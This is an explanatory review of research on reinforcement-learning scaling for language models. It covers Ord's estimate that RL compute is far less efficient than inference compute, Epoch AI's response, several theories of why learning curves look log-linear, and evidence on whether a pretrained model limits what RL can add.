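In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), Ord used OpenAI's charts to compare using more compute for reinforcement learning with using it to let the trained model reason for longer. Both panels of the o1 chart have the same vertical axis, and Ord estimated that both horizontal axes cover a hundredfold increase. A later version of the essay, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, includes an OpenAI chart with relative compute labels that confirm his estimate.

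The first three columns below give Ord's readings of the AIME charts. The last two are calculated from those readings, on the assumption that the lines are straight.

| Chart | Increase in compute | Change in score | Points per tenfold increase | Increase needed to go from 20% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, inference | 100 times | 20% to 80% | 30 | 100 times |
| o1, reinforcement learning | 100 times | 33% to 66% | 16.5 | about 4,300 times |
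| o1 and o3, reinforcement learning | 10,000 times | 26% to 88% | 15.5 | about 7,400 times |

Ord rounds the slope for reinforcement learning to half the slope for inference, or 15 points per tenfold increase. Gaining 60 points then takes four tenfold increases, which multiply to 10,000. In general, if inference adds a points per tenfold increase and reinforcement learning adds b points, the two give the same gain when

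increase in RL compute = (increase in inference compute)^(a/b)

With a = 30 and b = 15, the exponent is 2, so a hundredfold increase in inference compute corresponds to a 10,000-fold (100²) increase in RL compute, and a threefold increase corresponds to about a tenfold one.

Because the ratio of the slopes is an exponent, small errors in the slopes change the result a lot. If b were 20 instead of 15, the 10,000 would fall to 1,000, and if b were 12, it would rise to 100,000. The finding that inference beats reinforcement learning on this measure is much more reliable than the exact number. To reverse it, reinforcement learning would have to add more than 30 points per tenfold increase, about twice what Ord read from either chart.

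Ord also checked the ratio using a chart of performance against tokens used, on which o3 needed about a third as many tokens as o1 for the same score. This matches the rule if o3 had ten times as much RL compute. But other changes between the models may have caused some of the improvement, in which case the additional RL compute helped less than the rule implies. He found a similar threefold reduction from o3 to GPT-5, but OpenAI had not said how much RL compute GPT-5 used. Ord assumed another tenfold increase because it would fit the pattern, so this comparison adds little independent support.

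More reinforcement learning can take less total compute than longer answers, even if it is a less efficient use of compute, because a developer trains a model once but uses compute on every answer. Suppose pretraining and reinforcement learning each took one unit of compute. Increasing reinforcement learning tenfold adds 9 units. According to Ord's rule, making every answer three times as long gives about the same gain, which adds 2 units for every unit the developer would otherwise have spent on answers. The extra training therefore uses less compute if the developer expects to spend more than 4.5 units on answers at their original length.

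If reinforcement learning took only 1% of pretraining compute, as Ord suggests it may have for o1, the same calculation gives a threshold of 0.045 units. At that threshold, more reinforcement learning was an easy choice for any widely used model. Because the compute required has since risen, Ord forecasts that gains available for little compute will soon run out. He thinks the weak returns fit with how little information a model gets from each attempt.

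### Better answers or longer ones?

Reinforcement learning can improve a model's answers at the same length, and it can teach the model to make use of longer reasoning. Ord tried to separate these two effects in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*. He compared Anthropic's reasoning model Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumed was the model Anthropic had started from.

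Ord plotted the reasoning model's scores against the number of tokens it used and drew a line through them. He then found the score on that line at the length of the older model's answers. The difference between that score and the older model's is the gain at a fixed length. He attributed the rest of the improvement to longer reasoning.

| Test | Gain at the same length (points) | Gain from longer reasoning (points) | Share from longer reasoning |
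|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On the MATH problems, the longest reasoning used about 30 times as many tokens as the older model's answers. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had earlier suggested that only about half of the gain came from longer reasoning. They compared the older model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode off. Even then, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote about twice as much as the older model, so the half they attributed to training includes some gain from length.

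The results could change if Ord chose the wrong starting model, although he notes that with a better starting model, even less of the gain would come from reinforcement learning. His straight line is also a poor approximation for scores near 0% or 100%. He tried S-shaped curves for mock AIME and still found that longer reasoning contributed much more.

Most of the 28-point improvement on MATH needed both reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, so the percentages don't show how much credit each deserves. As Ord acknowledges, reinforcement learning made the longer reasoning productive. The older model would probably have gained little from 30 times as many tokens, because it had not learned to use them. The split is more useful as a guide to cost, because a user who wants most of the improvement has to pay for the longer answers each time.

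The balance can also change during training. At one point in training, Meta's Muse Spark learned to solve AIME problems with far fewer tokens, which reduced the compute needed for each answer. Comparing two finished models would show only the net result.

### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that, for tasks a model can already solve with enough reasoning, adding inference compute is often more efficient than adding RL compute. It also agrees that reinforcement learning makes new tasks possible largely by letting models work productively for longer. But it disputes the 10,000-fold figure and the idea that high inference costs will last.

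The figure comes from a few points on charts whose axes originally had no numbers. Ord's later version establishes the range of the o1 axes, but there are still few points, and the details of the training runs are unknown. Epoch AI also argues that OpenAI had little reason to use RL compute efficiently at the time, since it was a small part of the total cost. Better algorithms and more varied environments have probably improved the returns since then.

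For example, Epoch AI points to experiments by Khatri and colleagues, in which the ScaleRL recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO. Doubling OpenAI's slope from 15 to 30 points would reduce Ord's factor from 10,000 to 100, which would make RL compute as effective as inference compute. Epoch AI cautions that those experiments used far less compute than o1 and o3. The curves in the experiments also level off, so the slope depends on which part of the curve one measures.

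A more efficient method can raise scores without making the slope steeper. If it needs one sixth of the compute to reach every score, the curve moves to the left and keeps its slope. At 15 points per tenfold increase in compute, that adds about 12 points once, and gaining another 60 points still takes 10,000 times as much compute. A single efficiency figure isn't enough to tell whether xAI's reported sixfold improvement was of this kind or also changed the slope.

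Epoch AI illustrates the falling cost of inference by comparing two OpenAI models on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of them. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to solve the same share. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell by a factor of about three in eight months, equivalent to a factor of five in a year. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given level of performance generally falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 per year. It falls because smaller models learn to imitate larger ones, models reason more concisely, and hardware and software improve. At the faster rate, the cost of a task would fall from $50,000 to $500 in two years.

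Epoch AI admits that this trend may slow and that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of small models trained to imitate large ones. Even if the trend continues, it addresses only part of Ord's argument. Any given capability would soon become affordable, but the newest ones could still require long, expensive reasoning when they first appear. Falling prices also don't change how much extra RL compute it takes to improve the best model.

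The evidence supports a fairly modest version of Ord's claim. On AIME, OpenAI's early reasoning models gained about half as much from a tenfold increase in RL compute as from a tenfold increase in inference compute, and much of the benefit of their training came through longer reasoning. The 10,000-fold figure is an extrapolation from one company's results on one competition. The 2026 reports can't be used to confirm or refute it, because Meta and Microsoft measure their gains against training steps and Cursor has not published a comparable curve for inference.

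### What would test the ratio?

A company could test Ord's ratio by saving versions of one model after, say, 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 units of RL compute, then giving each version the same unseen problems several times with a different token limit each time. If Ord is right, each tenfold increase in RL compute should cut the number of tokens needed for a given score to about a third. If returns have improved as much as Epoch AI's example suggests, the number should fall to about a tenth.

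The same chart would show how reinforcement learning helps. If the later versions are better at every token limit, training has improved the reasoning itself. If they are better only at the higher limits, training has mainly taught the model to make use of more tokens.

The pretrained model, the tools and the mix of problems would have to stay the same. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (September 2026) notes that existing systems often change the data, training method, model size and inference compute together, and analyzes the contribution of each to competitive programming separately. The compute figures would have to include discarded attempts and restarts, which can use a lot of compute in runs like Microsoft's. The problems would also have to be hard enough that even the last version of the model fails many of them, which rules out AIME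 for the strongest current models.

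## Why do the gains look logarithmic?

Almost any smooth curve looks nearly straight over a short enough stretch, which accounts for some of the log-linear growth in published charts. But each further gain also takes more data or compute, and researchers have offered several reasons: the patterns and problems a model hasn't learned yet are rarer or harder than the ones it has, a pass-or-fail verdict contains little information, and training shifts a model only gradually toward strategies that work. Each explanation has some evidence, but researchers can't yet use any of them to predict how steep a curve will be.

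### Small exponents look like straight lines

Suppose a model's failure rate follows the power law 0.6 × X^(−0.1), where X is the amount of data or compute. The table compares the model's success rate with a line that rises 10 points for every tenfold increase in X, which is straight when X is on a logarithmic axis.

| X | Power law (% solved) | Straight line (% solved) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 |
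| 10 | 52 | 50 |
| 100 | 62 | 60 |
| 1,000 | 70 | 70 |
| 10,000 | 76 | 80 |
| 100,000 | 81 | 90 |
| 1,000,000 | 85 | 100 |

Up to X = 1,000, the straight line and the power law never differ by more than 3 points, although the power law's gains have already shrunk from 12 points to 8. At X = 1,000,000, the straight line predicts a perfect score, while the power law predicts that 15% of the problems will remain unsolved.

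The gains look logarithmic because the exponent is small. When k × ln(X) is small, X^(−k) is approximately 1 − k × ln(X), which is exactly log-linear. With an exponent of 0.3 instead of 0.1, the success rate would go from 40% to 70%, 85% and 92% over three tenfold increases in X, which is clearly not a straight line. The exponents that Tan and colleagues found for reinforcement learning were at most about 0.11, so their curves would look log-linear over most affordable ranges.

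Fitted ceilings can be just as uncertain. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng and colleagues fitted the saturating curve to the same programming scores twice, once with compute measured in GPU-hours and once in training steps. For the run that included programming problems, the ceiling was 48.5% using GPU-hours and 38.0% using training steps. For the run on mathematics alone, the ceiling was 100% in both fits, although the model had only improved from 29.4% to 35.3%. Cheng and colleagues warn that such values describe the local trend and do not establish a long-run limit.

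None of this explains why the exponents are small, or in other words why each further gain costs so much.

### Rare patterns in annotated data

Common patterns make up most of any dataset, so a model encounters them early and rare ones much later. A random sample of 1,000 examples almost certainly includes a pattern that occurs once in 100 examples, but it has a 37% chance of missing one that occurs once in 1,000.

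In *Learning Curve Theory*, Hutter (2021) turned this into about the simplest possible model of learning. His learner memorizes the label of every pattern it has seen and fails only on patterns that are new to it. If pattern i makes up a fraction fᵢ of the data, the expected error after n examples is

error = sum over all patterns of fᵢ × (1 − fᵢ)^n

Each term is the chance that the next example contains pattern i, multiplied by the chance that none of the first n did. Patterns much more common than 1 in n have almost certainly appeared already, and any single pattern much rarer than that hardly ever comes up in a test. The errors therefore come mostly from patterns that occur around 1 time in n. As n grows, they come from rarer patterns.

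How fast the error falls depends on how many rare patterns there are. Word frequencies in text roughly follow Zipf's law, in which the frequency of the i-th most common word is proportional to a power of i. If the patterns follow such a law, with frequencies proportional to i^(−(α+1)), Hutter's model gives

error ∝ n^(−β), where β = α / (1 + α)

With α = 1, it takes four times as much data to halve the error. With α = 0.1, the tail of rare patterns is much longer and β is only 0.09, so a tenfold increase in data reduces the error by 19%.

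This could explain why Hestness and colleagues measured such small exponents. Hutter points out that the theories predicting larger exponents describe models with a fixed, finite number of things to learn, and he conjectures that smaller exponents require data of unlimited complexity. In his model, the exponent of 0.309 for image classification corresponds to α = 0.45, and the exponent of 0.066 for next-word prediction corresponds to α = 0.07. But converting the exponents to values of α doesn't explain them unless someone measures α separately.

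The distribution of patterns may also not have a long tail. If there were 1,000 equally common patterns, the error would fall exponentially, from 37% after 1,000 examples to 0.7% after 5,000. Hutter concludes that whether the error follows a power law depends on the data. His learner also can't generalize, so training it on a problem about Beth baking four batches of two dozen cookies wouldn't help it solve one about five batches of three dozen.

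Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, replaced memorized patterns with skills. They assume that a model either has a skill or lacks it, that it learns the most useful skills first, and that how often each skill is needed to predict text follows Zipf's law. The loss remaining after the model has learned n skills is then proportional to n^(−α). If every skill takes the same number of parameters, a model with ten times as many parameters can hold ten times as many skills, so the exponent for model size is also α.

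Data works differently. Suppose a model needs to see some minimum number of examples of a skill to learn it. Learning ten times as many skills then takes 10^(α+1) times as much data, because the rarest of them appear that much less often. The exponent for data is therefore α / (α + 1), the same as Hutter's.

Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial task with 500 subtasks. In each one, a small network had to tell whether the number of ones in three particular positions of a 100-digit string of zeros and ones was odd or even. The subtasks' frequencies followed Zipf's law with α = 0.4, so the most common ones appeared far more often than the rest. The network learned each subtask rather abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, but these hundreds of small jumps averaged out to a loss that fell smoothly as a power law.

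The evidence is much weaker for language models. In the Pythia family, excluding the largest model, loss fell with model size as a power law with an exponent of 0.083. The theory therefore predicts that skill frequencies fall with a slope of −1.083. To check this, Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well and grouped those that would have changed its parameters in similar ways. One group, for example, contained tokens that continue a sequence of numbers. Group sizes fell with a slope of about −1.24, and the team put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more.

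That is consistent with the prediction, but it would also be consistent with many others. A slope between −1.04 and −1.44 means an α between 0.04 and 0.44, which gives data exponents between 0.04 and 0.31. Nearly all the exponents Hestness and colleagues measured, from text to images, fall in this range.

The model also implies that the exponent for data should be smaller than the exponent for parameters. Kaplan and colleagues found the reverse for language models, 0.095 for data and 0.076 for parameters. From their parameter exponent, the theory would predict 0.071 for data. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports a similar mismatch for training steps: the theory predicts the exponent for model size well but usually underestimates the one for steps.

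Michaud and colleagues consider their riskiest assumption to be that everything a model learns comes in separate pieces. On most tokens, predictions improved at several model sizes instead of in one jump. They interpret this as many skills contributing to one prediction, but acknowledge that a single smooth process might be a simpler explanation. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) keeps the power law but derives the distribution of subtasks instead of assuming it, and its networks learn many subtasks gradually and in parallel.

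The shape of the learning curve can depend on the structure of the data. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) studied artificial data generated by several levels of nested rules, somewhat like a grammar. Once a network has enough examples to work out the lowest level of rules, the higher levels become easier to learn, so its learning curve is S-shaped. Each extra level multiplies the data needed to reach the steep part of the curve by a constant factor. Real text has both nested structure and a long tail of rare items, and there is no agreed theory of how the two together affect the curve.

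### Hard problems in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model can be slow to learn from a problem it rarely solves, even if that problem is common in the training set. A model that solves a problem with probability p needs on average 1/p attempts for its first success. At p = 0.1 that is 10 attempts, and at p = 0.001 it is 1,000.

Suppose that problem difficulty is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that as many problems have p between 0.1 and 0.01 as between 0.01 and 0.001. Then each tenfold increase in attempts brings the same additional share of the problems within reach. Such a spread could arise from differences in problem length. If a model gets each step of a solution right with 90% probability, it solves a 10-step problem 35% of the time and a 20-step problem 12% of the time. Each additional step multiplies p by 0.9, so if problem lengths are spread evenly,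 the values of p are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale.

When problems are spread this way between p = 1 and p = 0.00001, a model solves the following share of them at least once.

| Attempts per problem | Solved at least once (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | – |
| 10 | 25 | 17 |
| 100 | 45 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 65 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 84 | 19 |
| 100,000 | 98 | 14 |

Performance grows almost log-linearly until the model can solve the hardest problems in the set, then stops growing because no harder problems are left.

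Real problem sets give different shapes. Cheng and colleagues sampled 1,024 attempts at each problem from the pretrained 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The table shows the model's pass@k before any reinforcement learning.

| Test | 1 attempt (%) | 4 (%) | 16 (%) | 64 (%) | 256 (%) | 1,024 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 12 | 23 | 33 | 46 | 62 | 77 |
| CodeContests (programming) | 20 | 32 | 43 | 51 | 58 | 63 |
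| MATH500 | 73 | 86 | 91 | 94 | 96 | 98 |

On AIME 2025, each fourfold increase in attempts added between 10 and 16 points, which is roughly log-linear for a test with only 30 problems. On CodeContests, the gains shrank steadily. Each fourfold increase removed between 12% and 16% of the remaining failures, so the failure rate followed something close to a power law. The MATH500 scores bend sharply because the model could already solve most of the problems.

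*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains when repeated attempts produce a power law. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance that k independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially. At p = 0.1, it is 35% after 10 attempts and 0.003% after 100. The average failure rate over a whole test can still follow a power law if the test contains enough problems with a very small p. An exponent of b arises when the number of problems near p = 0 varies as p^(b−1), and the paper proves that, under mild conditions, it arises only then. (Strictly, the law applies to the negative logarithm of the success rate, which is almost the same as the failure rate when failures are few.) When Pythia models attempted 128 competition mathematics problems, their pass rates on single problems and on the whole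 set behaved as the theory predicts.

All this concerns a model that makes more attempts without learning from them. In group-based training, as described earlier, only groups with mixed results are useful. For a group of G independent attempts, the chance that it contains both successes and failures is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

With groups of 16, the number that Cheng and colleagues used in training, this gives:

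| Chance of success p | Groups with both outcomes | Attempts needed per such group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.997% | 16 |
| 0.1 | 81.5% | 20 |
| 0.01 | 14.9% | 108 |
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 1,008 |

At p = 0.001, about 1 group in 63 is useful, so each useful group again takes roughly 1/p attempts. Larger groups don't help. A group of 64 has a 6.2% chance of containing both outcomes but uses four times as many attempts, so each useful group still takes about 1,030 attempts. The formula also gives the same result for p and 1 − p, so a problem that the model solves 99.9% of the time produces as few useful groups as one it solves 0.1% of the time. Eliminating a model's last occasional mistakes therefore takes many attempts too.

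The calculation also leaves out the effect of training on p. If practice on easy problems makes the model more likely to solve hard ones, it needs fewer than the 1/p attempts implied by its original success rate. There is some indirect evidence for this. If the model had a 90% chance of getting each step right, the expected number of attempts before the first success would grow exponentially with the number of steps, from 3 for 10 steps to about 38,000 for 100. In *Can RL Teach Long-Horizon Reasoning to LLMs?*, however, compute grew only as a power of the number of steps, and starting with shorter proofs reduced it further. The most likely reason is that the model learned skills from the shorter proofs that the longer ones also required.

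Developers can therefore influence the curve by choosing problems of the right difficulty. *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) analyzes the ratio of the compute allowed for an attempt to the compute the model is expected to need to find a solution. The learning signal is strongest when this ratio is about 1, and in experiments the best values were between 1.5 and 2. However, the proofs assume a continuous score, and the paper leaves the pass-or-fail case open.

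### How much can a model learn from one verdict?

The success rate also determines how much information a verdict contains. Information theory measures this in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. For an attempt that succeeds with probability p, the average is

bits per verdict = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

When the model's success rate p is 0.5, a verdict provides 1 bit of information on average, which is the maximum. At p = 0.01, the average is 0.08 bits. A success then provides 6.6 bits, but it happens only about once in 100 attempts, and the 99 failures provide almost no information.

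In pretraining, by contrast, the model gets feedback on every token. Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, estimates how much information that feedback provides. Picking one token out of a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits. Once the model has learned how common each token is, it can learn about 11 bits from each one. Most tokens are fairly predictable from the text before them, so Ord settles on about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining.

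Ord then assumes that a reasoning model writes at least 10,000 tokens before the verdict, since DeepSeek's R1 used about 12,000 to 23,000 on each AIME problem. That works out to less than 0.0001 bits per token. For software tasks that would take a person more than an hour, he guesses that an attempt takes a million tokens or more. He concludes that reinforcement learning gives a model 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information than pretraining does for the same compute. If pretraining provides 3 bits per token, the ends of his range correspond to attempts of about 330 and 330,000 tokens, and a million-token attempt would provide 3,000,000 times less information per token than pretraining.

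Ord stresses that these are upper limits on what a model could learn, not measurements of what it does learn. The post *bits per sample* separates the two causes of the gap by writing bits per unit of compute as samples per unit of compute times bits per sample. Longer attempts reduce the first factor, and success rates far from 50% reduce the second.

A low rate of information doesn't by itself produce diminishing returns. If attempts were always 1,000 times less informative than a stretch of pretraining, the learning curve would move to the right on a logarithmic axis but keep its slope. A low rate can explain slowing growth only if it keeps falling as training goes on. That could well happen when developers move on to longer and harder tasks. Going from attempts of 1,000 tokens with a success rate of 50% to attempts of 100,000 tokens with a success rate of 1% would reduce the information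 per token by a factor of about 1,200.

Reinforcement learning also works better than the size of Ord's gap would suggest, and the post *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) calls its success puzzling for this reason. One reply is that some bits are much more valuable than others. A developer who trains eight versions of a model and keeps the best one uses at most 3 bits of information to choose it. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proves this limit under certain assumptions, but also notes that a single bit can be enough to choose a perfect candidate over a poor one.

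In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) froze a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters and trained only 13 numbers, which together take up 26 bytes. Reinforcement learning on GSM8K raised the model's score from 76% to 91%, while supervised fine-tuning of the same 13 numbers raised it to only 83%. With 120 numbers, reinforcement learning reached 95% and supervised fine-tuning reached 84%.

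Their explanation is that a worked solution contains a lot of information that is irrelevant to getting the answer right. A model that imitates a solution to Beth's problem also has to learn its wording, its layout and the order of its steps, and nothing in the text marks which parts matter. In reinforcement learning, the verdict on each attempt helps separate what matters from what doesn't. Over many attempts, whatever correlates with success accumulates in the model, and irrelevant variation cancels out.

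Information was evidently not the bottleneck in this experiment. Three passes over about 7,500 problems, with four attempts per problem in each pass, make about 90,000 attempts. These give up to 90,000 bits of verdicts, more than 400 times what the 13 numbers can store. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* found that training a very small addition to a frozen model worked as well in reinforcement learning as adjusting all the parameters. The lab said it had expected this from information theory.

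GSM8K is an easy test for such a model, though. In another comparison by Morris and colleagues, the same model scores 88.2% on GSM8K before this training, so part of the gain from 76% may come from the way it presents its answers. Training 13 numbers on harder problems raised the average over six mathematics tests from 40.3% to 50.1%, and training all the parameters raised it to 55.2%. Morris and colleagues suspect that Qwen's pretraining data included similar problems, since Llama models needed larger updates. A few hundred bits may therefore be enough to bring out a skill that a model mostly has, but these results don't show that they would be enough to teach it a new one.

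Another reply is that a verdict can contain more than one bit. In training, Cheng and colleagues scored each program by the share of ten tests it passed. That allows eleven possible scores, so one attempt can provide up to 3.5 bits. A verifier that checked each of the three calculations in Beth's problem could provide up to 3 bits and would also show where an attempt went wrong. Ord accepts that partial credit could help, but doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from a finer score. Some tasks also have no sensible way to award partial credit.

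Ord guesses that the shortage of information limits how broadly a model learns. Reinforcement learning would still make it very good at the tasks it practises, but would produce fewer of the unplanned abilities that came with more pretraining. The available evidence is mixed. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, Cheng and colleagues' Qwen model improved on 8 of 14 tests outside mathematics and got worse on 6. The same model trained to imitate written solutions, which contain far more bits, improved on only 4. This suggests that more bits per example don't guarantee broader learning, although the comparison is with supervised fine-tuning, not pretraining.

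### A gradual shift between strategies

Cheng and colleagues offer an explanation that starts from what happens inside a training run. They compared Qwen's solutions to 240 questions before and after reinforcement learning, with 16 attempts at each. One question asked for the smallest difference between two numbers in a list that are at least a certain distance apart. Before training, the model used three methods: eight attempts searched a sorted list, six compared the numbers pair by pair, and two went through the positions in order of value. After training, all 16 attempts searched a sorted list. Over all the questions, the average number of methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. (Whether training also produces new methods is a separate question.)

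Their theory splits an attempt into two parts. The model first chooses a strategy and then carries it out. Training gradually moves probability from strategies that fail to strategies that work, and the score rises as this happens. To turn this into a formula for the learning curve, Cheng and colleagues make several simplifying assumptions:

- Training uses a single problem, and the test problems resemble it enough to benefit from the same shift in strategy.
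- At the point where the analysis begins, all the valid strategies are equally likely, and so are all the invalid ones.
- From then on, the model's skill at carrying out a strategy stays fixed, and training doesn't affect how well it carries out strategies on the test problems.
- The parameters change continuously, and elapsed training time stands in for compute.
- The penalty for moving away from the starting model is almost zero.

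Let π be the probability that the model chooses a valid strategy for the training problem. Their equations then reduce to

change in π per unit of compute = constant × π² × (1 − π)²

Progress is fastest at π = 0.5 and very slow near 0 and 1, for two reasons. As with groups of attempts, a model learns most about which strategies work when its attempts often include both successes and failures. A small change in its preferences also affects its choice most when it is about equally likely to choose either way.

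The equation gives the compute that a model starting at π = 0.1 needs to reach other values of π. In the table, one unit is the compute needed to reach 0.5.

| Probability of a valid strategy | Compute needed |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 1.27 |
| 0.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.99 | 9.1 |
| 0.999 | 77 |

Going from 0.5 to 0.9 takes as much compute as going from 0.1 to 0.5, and going from 0.9 to 0.99 takes about seven times that amount. On a logarithmic axis, the curve is S-shaped and nearly straight in the middle.

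Cheng and colleagues prove that both log-linear growth and the saturating curve used by Khatri and colleagues stay close to the true curve as long as π stays within a limited range. Once that range is narrow enough, halving its width cuts the largest error of either formula to about a quarter. This would be true of practically any smooth curve, not just those from reinforcement learning. The theory adds a mechanism and explicit limits on the error. The main text puts these limits below 1 percentage point for ranges up to 30 points wide. However, one of the paper's examples, in which π rises from 0.65 to 0.95, gives limits of 4.90 points for the saturating curve and 1.75 for the log-linear one. Errors that large would hide the difference between the two formulas in most real runs.

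The assumptions leave out that a real run uses thousands of problems, and that the model gets better at carrying out its strategies as well as at choosing them. The equation also gives much steeper curves than researchers observe. A model that carried out every valid strategy perfectly would go from 50% to 80% on its training problem with only 1.5 times as much compute. Ord reads OpenAI's charts as showing that the company's early reasoning models gained about 15 points from a tenfold increase in compute. Averaging over test problems that benefit to different degrees would flatten the theoretical curve. The amount of flattening depends on how closely each test problem resembles the training problem, and nobody has measured that for a real model in advance.

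### Which observations would support each explanation?

These explanations are compatible. A hard problem produces few successes and therefore little information, and both slow the shift toward better strategies. But the explanations make different predictions that researchers can check.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Small exponents over a short range | Several formulas fit equally well until the data cover a much wider range | Strong, but it says nothing about why gains become expensive |
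| Rare patterns | Models learn common skills before rare ones, and the frequency of skills sets the exponent | Good for artificial tasks, weak for language models |
| Hard problems | The spread of success rates across problems sets the shape of the curve | Good for repeated attempts by a fixed model, indirect for training |
| Little information per verdict | Long attempts and very high or low success rates slow training, and richer feedback speeds it up | Sound as an upper limit, but useful learning can take very few bits |
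| Shift between strategies | The model uses fewer methods per problem, and other tests improve only where the same methods work | Seen in one Qwen model, with a formula that rests on one training problem |

None of these explanations predicts the slopes that researchers have measured, such as the exponents in Tan and colleagues' work, which level off at 0.135 and 0.089 for two families of models, or the steepness of close to 2 in Khatri and colleagues' runs. Each explanation contains at least one number, such as the frequency of rare skills or the resemblance between problems, that researchers have so far had to choose to fit the curve.

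For repeated sampling, Schaeffer and colleagues predicted the exponent from an estimate of the spread of success rates across problems. On artificial data with a known exponent, this gave about a tenth of the error of fitting a line directly to the scores. A similar test for reinforcement learning would measure the pretrained model's success rate on every training problem and predict the learning curve before training starts. It would also require an estimate of how much practice on one problem improves the model's chances on the others, which is probably the hardest part because it can change during the run.

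## Does the pretrained model limit what reinforcement learning can add?

The pretrained model strongly affects how much reinforcement learning can improve it, but nobody has shown that it sets a fixed limit. On many mathematics tests, reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable but slightly reduces the number of problems it can solve when given hundreds of attempts at each. On some other tasks, reinforcement learning increases that number. In chess experiments from July 2026, better pretraining led to higher scores after reinforcement learning and faster improvement as the amount of reinforcement learning increased.

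### Where a ceiling could come from

Suppose a pretrained model can solve 70 of 100 problems given enough attempts, and never solves the other 30. If reinforcement learning only makes the model's existing solutions more frequent, pass@1 can't rise above 70%, however much compute the developer uses. The ceiling would then be the model's coverage, meaning its pass@k when k is large, and only a better pretrained model or a different kind of training could raise it.

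Reinforcement learning in general is not limited by a pretrained model. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that programs such as AlphaGo Zero learned Go from scratch and kept improving. A language model can't start from scratch, because it chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step and random text almost never solves a problem. Pretraining makes correct answers likely enough to find, but it also keeps most attempts close to what the model already tends to write. Attempts that stray far from this are usually nonsense, so the verifier rejects them and training makes them even rarer.

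In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, a larger batch raised the ceiling of the fitted training curve even though the starting model stayed the same. A fitted ceiling therefore isn't necessarily a limit set by the pretrained model.

### Pretrained models that catch up

Yue and colleagues compared base models with the same models after reinforcement learning, allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem. They tested mathematics, programming and questions about images, mostly with Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. The models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems with one attempt each, but the base models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics test, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts.

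To see how this develops during training, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and held out another 821.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 (%) | Training problems, pass@256 (%) | Held-out problems, pass@1 (%) | Held-out problems, pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
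| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

On the held-out problems, the last 150 steps raised pass@1 by 1.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 2.7 points. Coverage fell even on the training problems. With 128 problems per step, the model had gone through the training set about 29 times by the end, so some of the decline may come from repetition. In shorter runs with six different algorithms, held-out pass@256 ended between 67.0% and 69.7%, close to where it started.

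These runs also stopped far below the supposed ceiling. After 450 steps, the model solved 28.3% of the held-out problems in one attempt, while the pretrained model solved 69.1% of them within 256 attempts. If that 69.1% is the limit, training could still have added about 41 points. Yue and colleagues found a similar gap with all six algorithms and concluded that current methods make poor use of what the pretrained model can already do.

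Before reinforcement learning, a Qwen model solved 23 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024 within 1,024 attempts. After training, it solved 19, all of them among those 23. On a set of programming problems, the model solved 23 before training and 20 after, including one it had not solved before.

For two of the AIME problems, the researchers also calculated how likely the pretrained model was to produce the solutions the model gave after reinforcement learning. Those solutions were about as probable as the likelier of the pretrained model's own. This fits the idea that reinforcement learning had only made existing solutions more common, though two problems are a very small sample.

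Training also makes a model's attempts more alike, which reduces the benefit of making many of them. When Yue and colleagues sampled the trained model more randomly, so that its output was as varied as the untrained model's, its coverage improved a little but stayed below the untrained model's. The loss of variety therefore explains only part of the difference in coverage.

By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on solutions from R1, a stronger model, had clearly higher coverage than its pretrained starting point at every number of attempts. Supervised fine-tuning can therefore add solutions that the smaller model hardly ever produced before. But DeepSeek trained R1 partly by reinforcement learning, so this result doesn't show that imitation can replace reinforcement learning.

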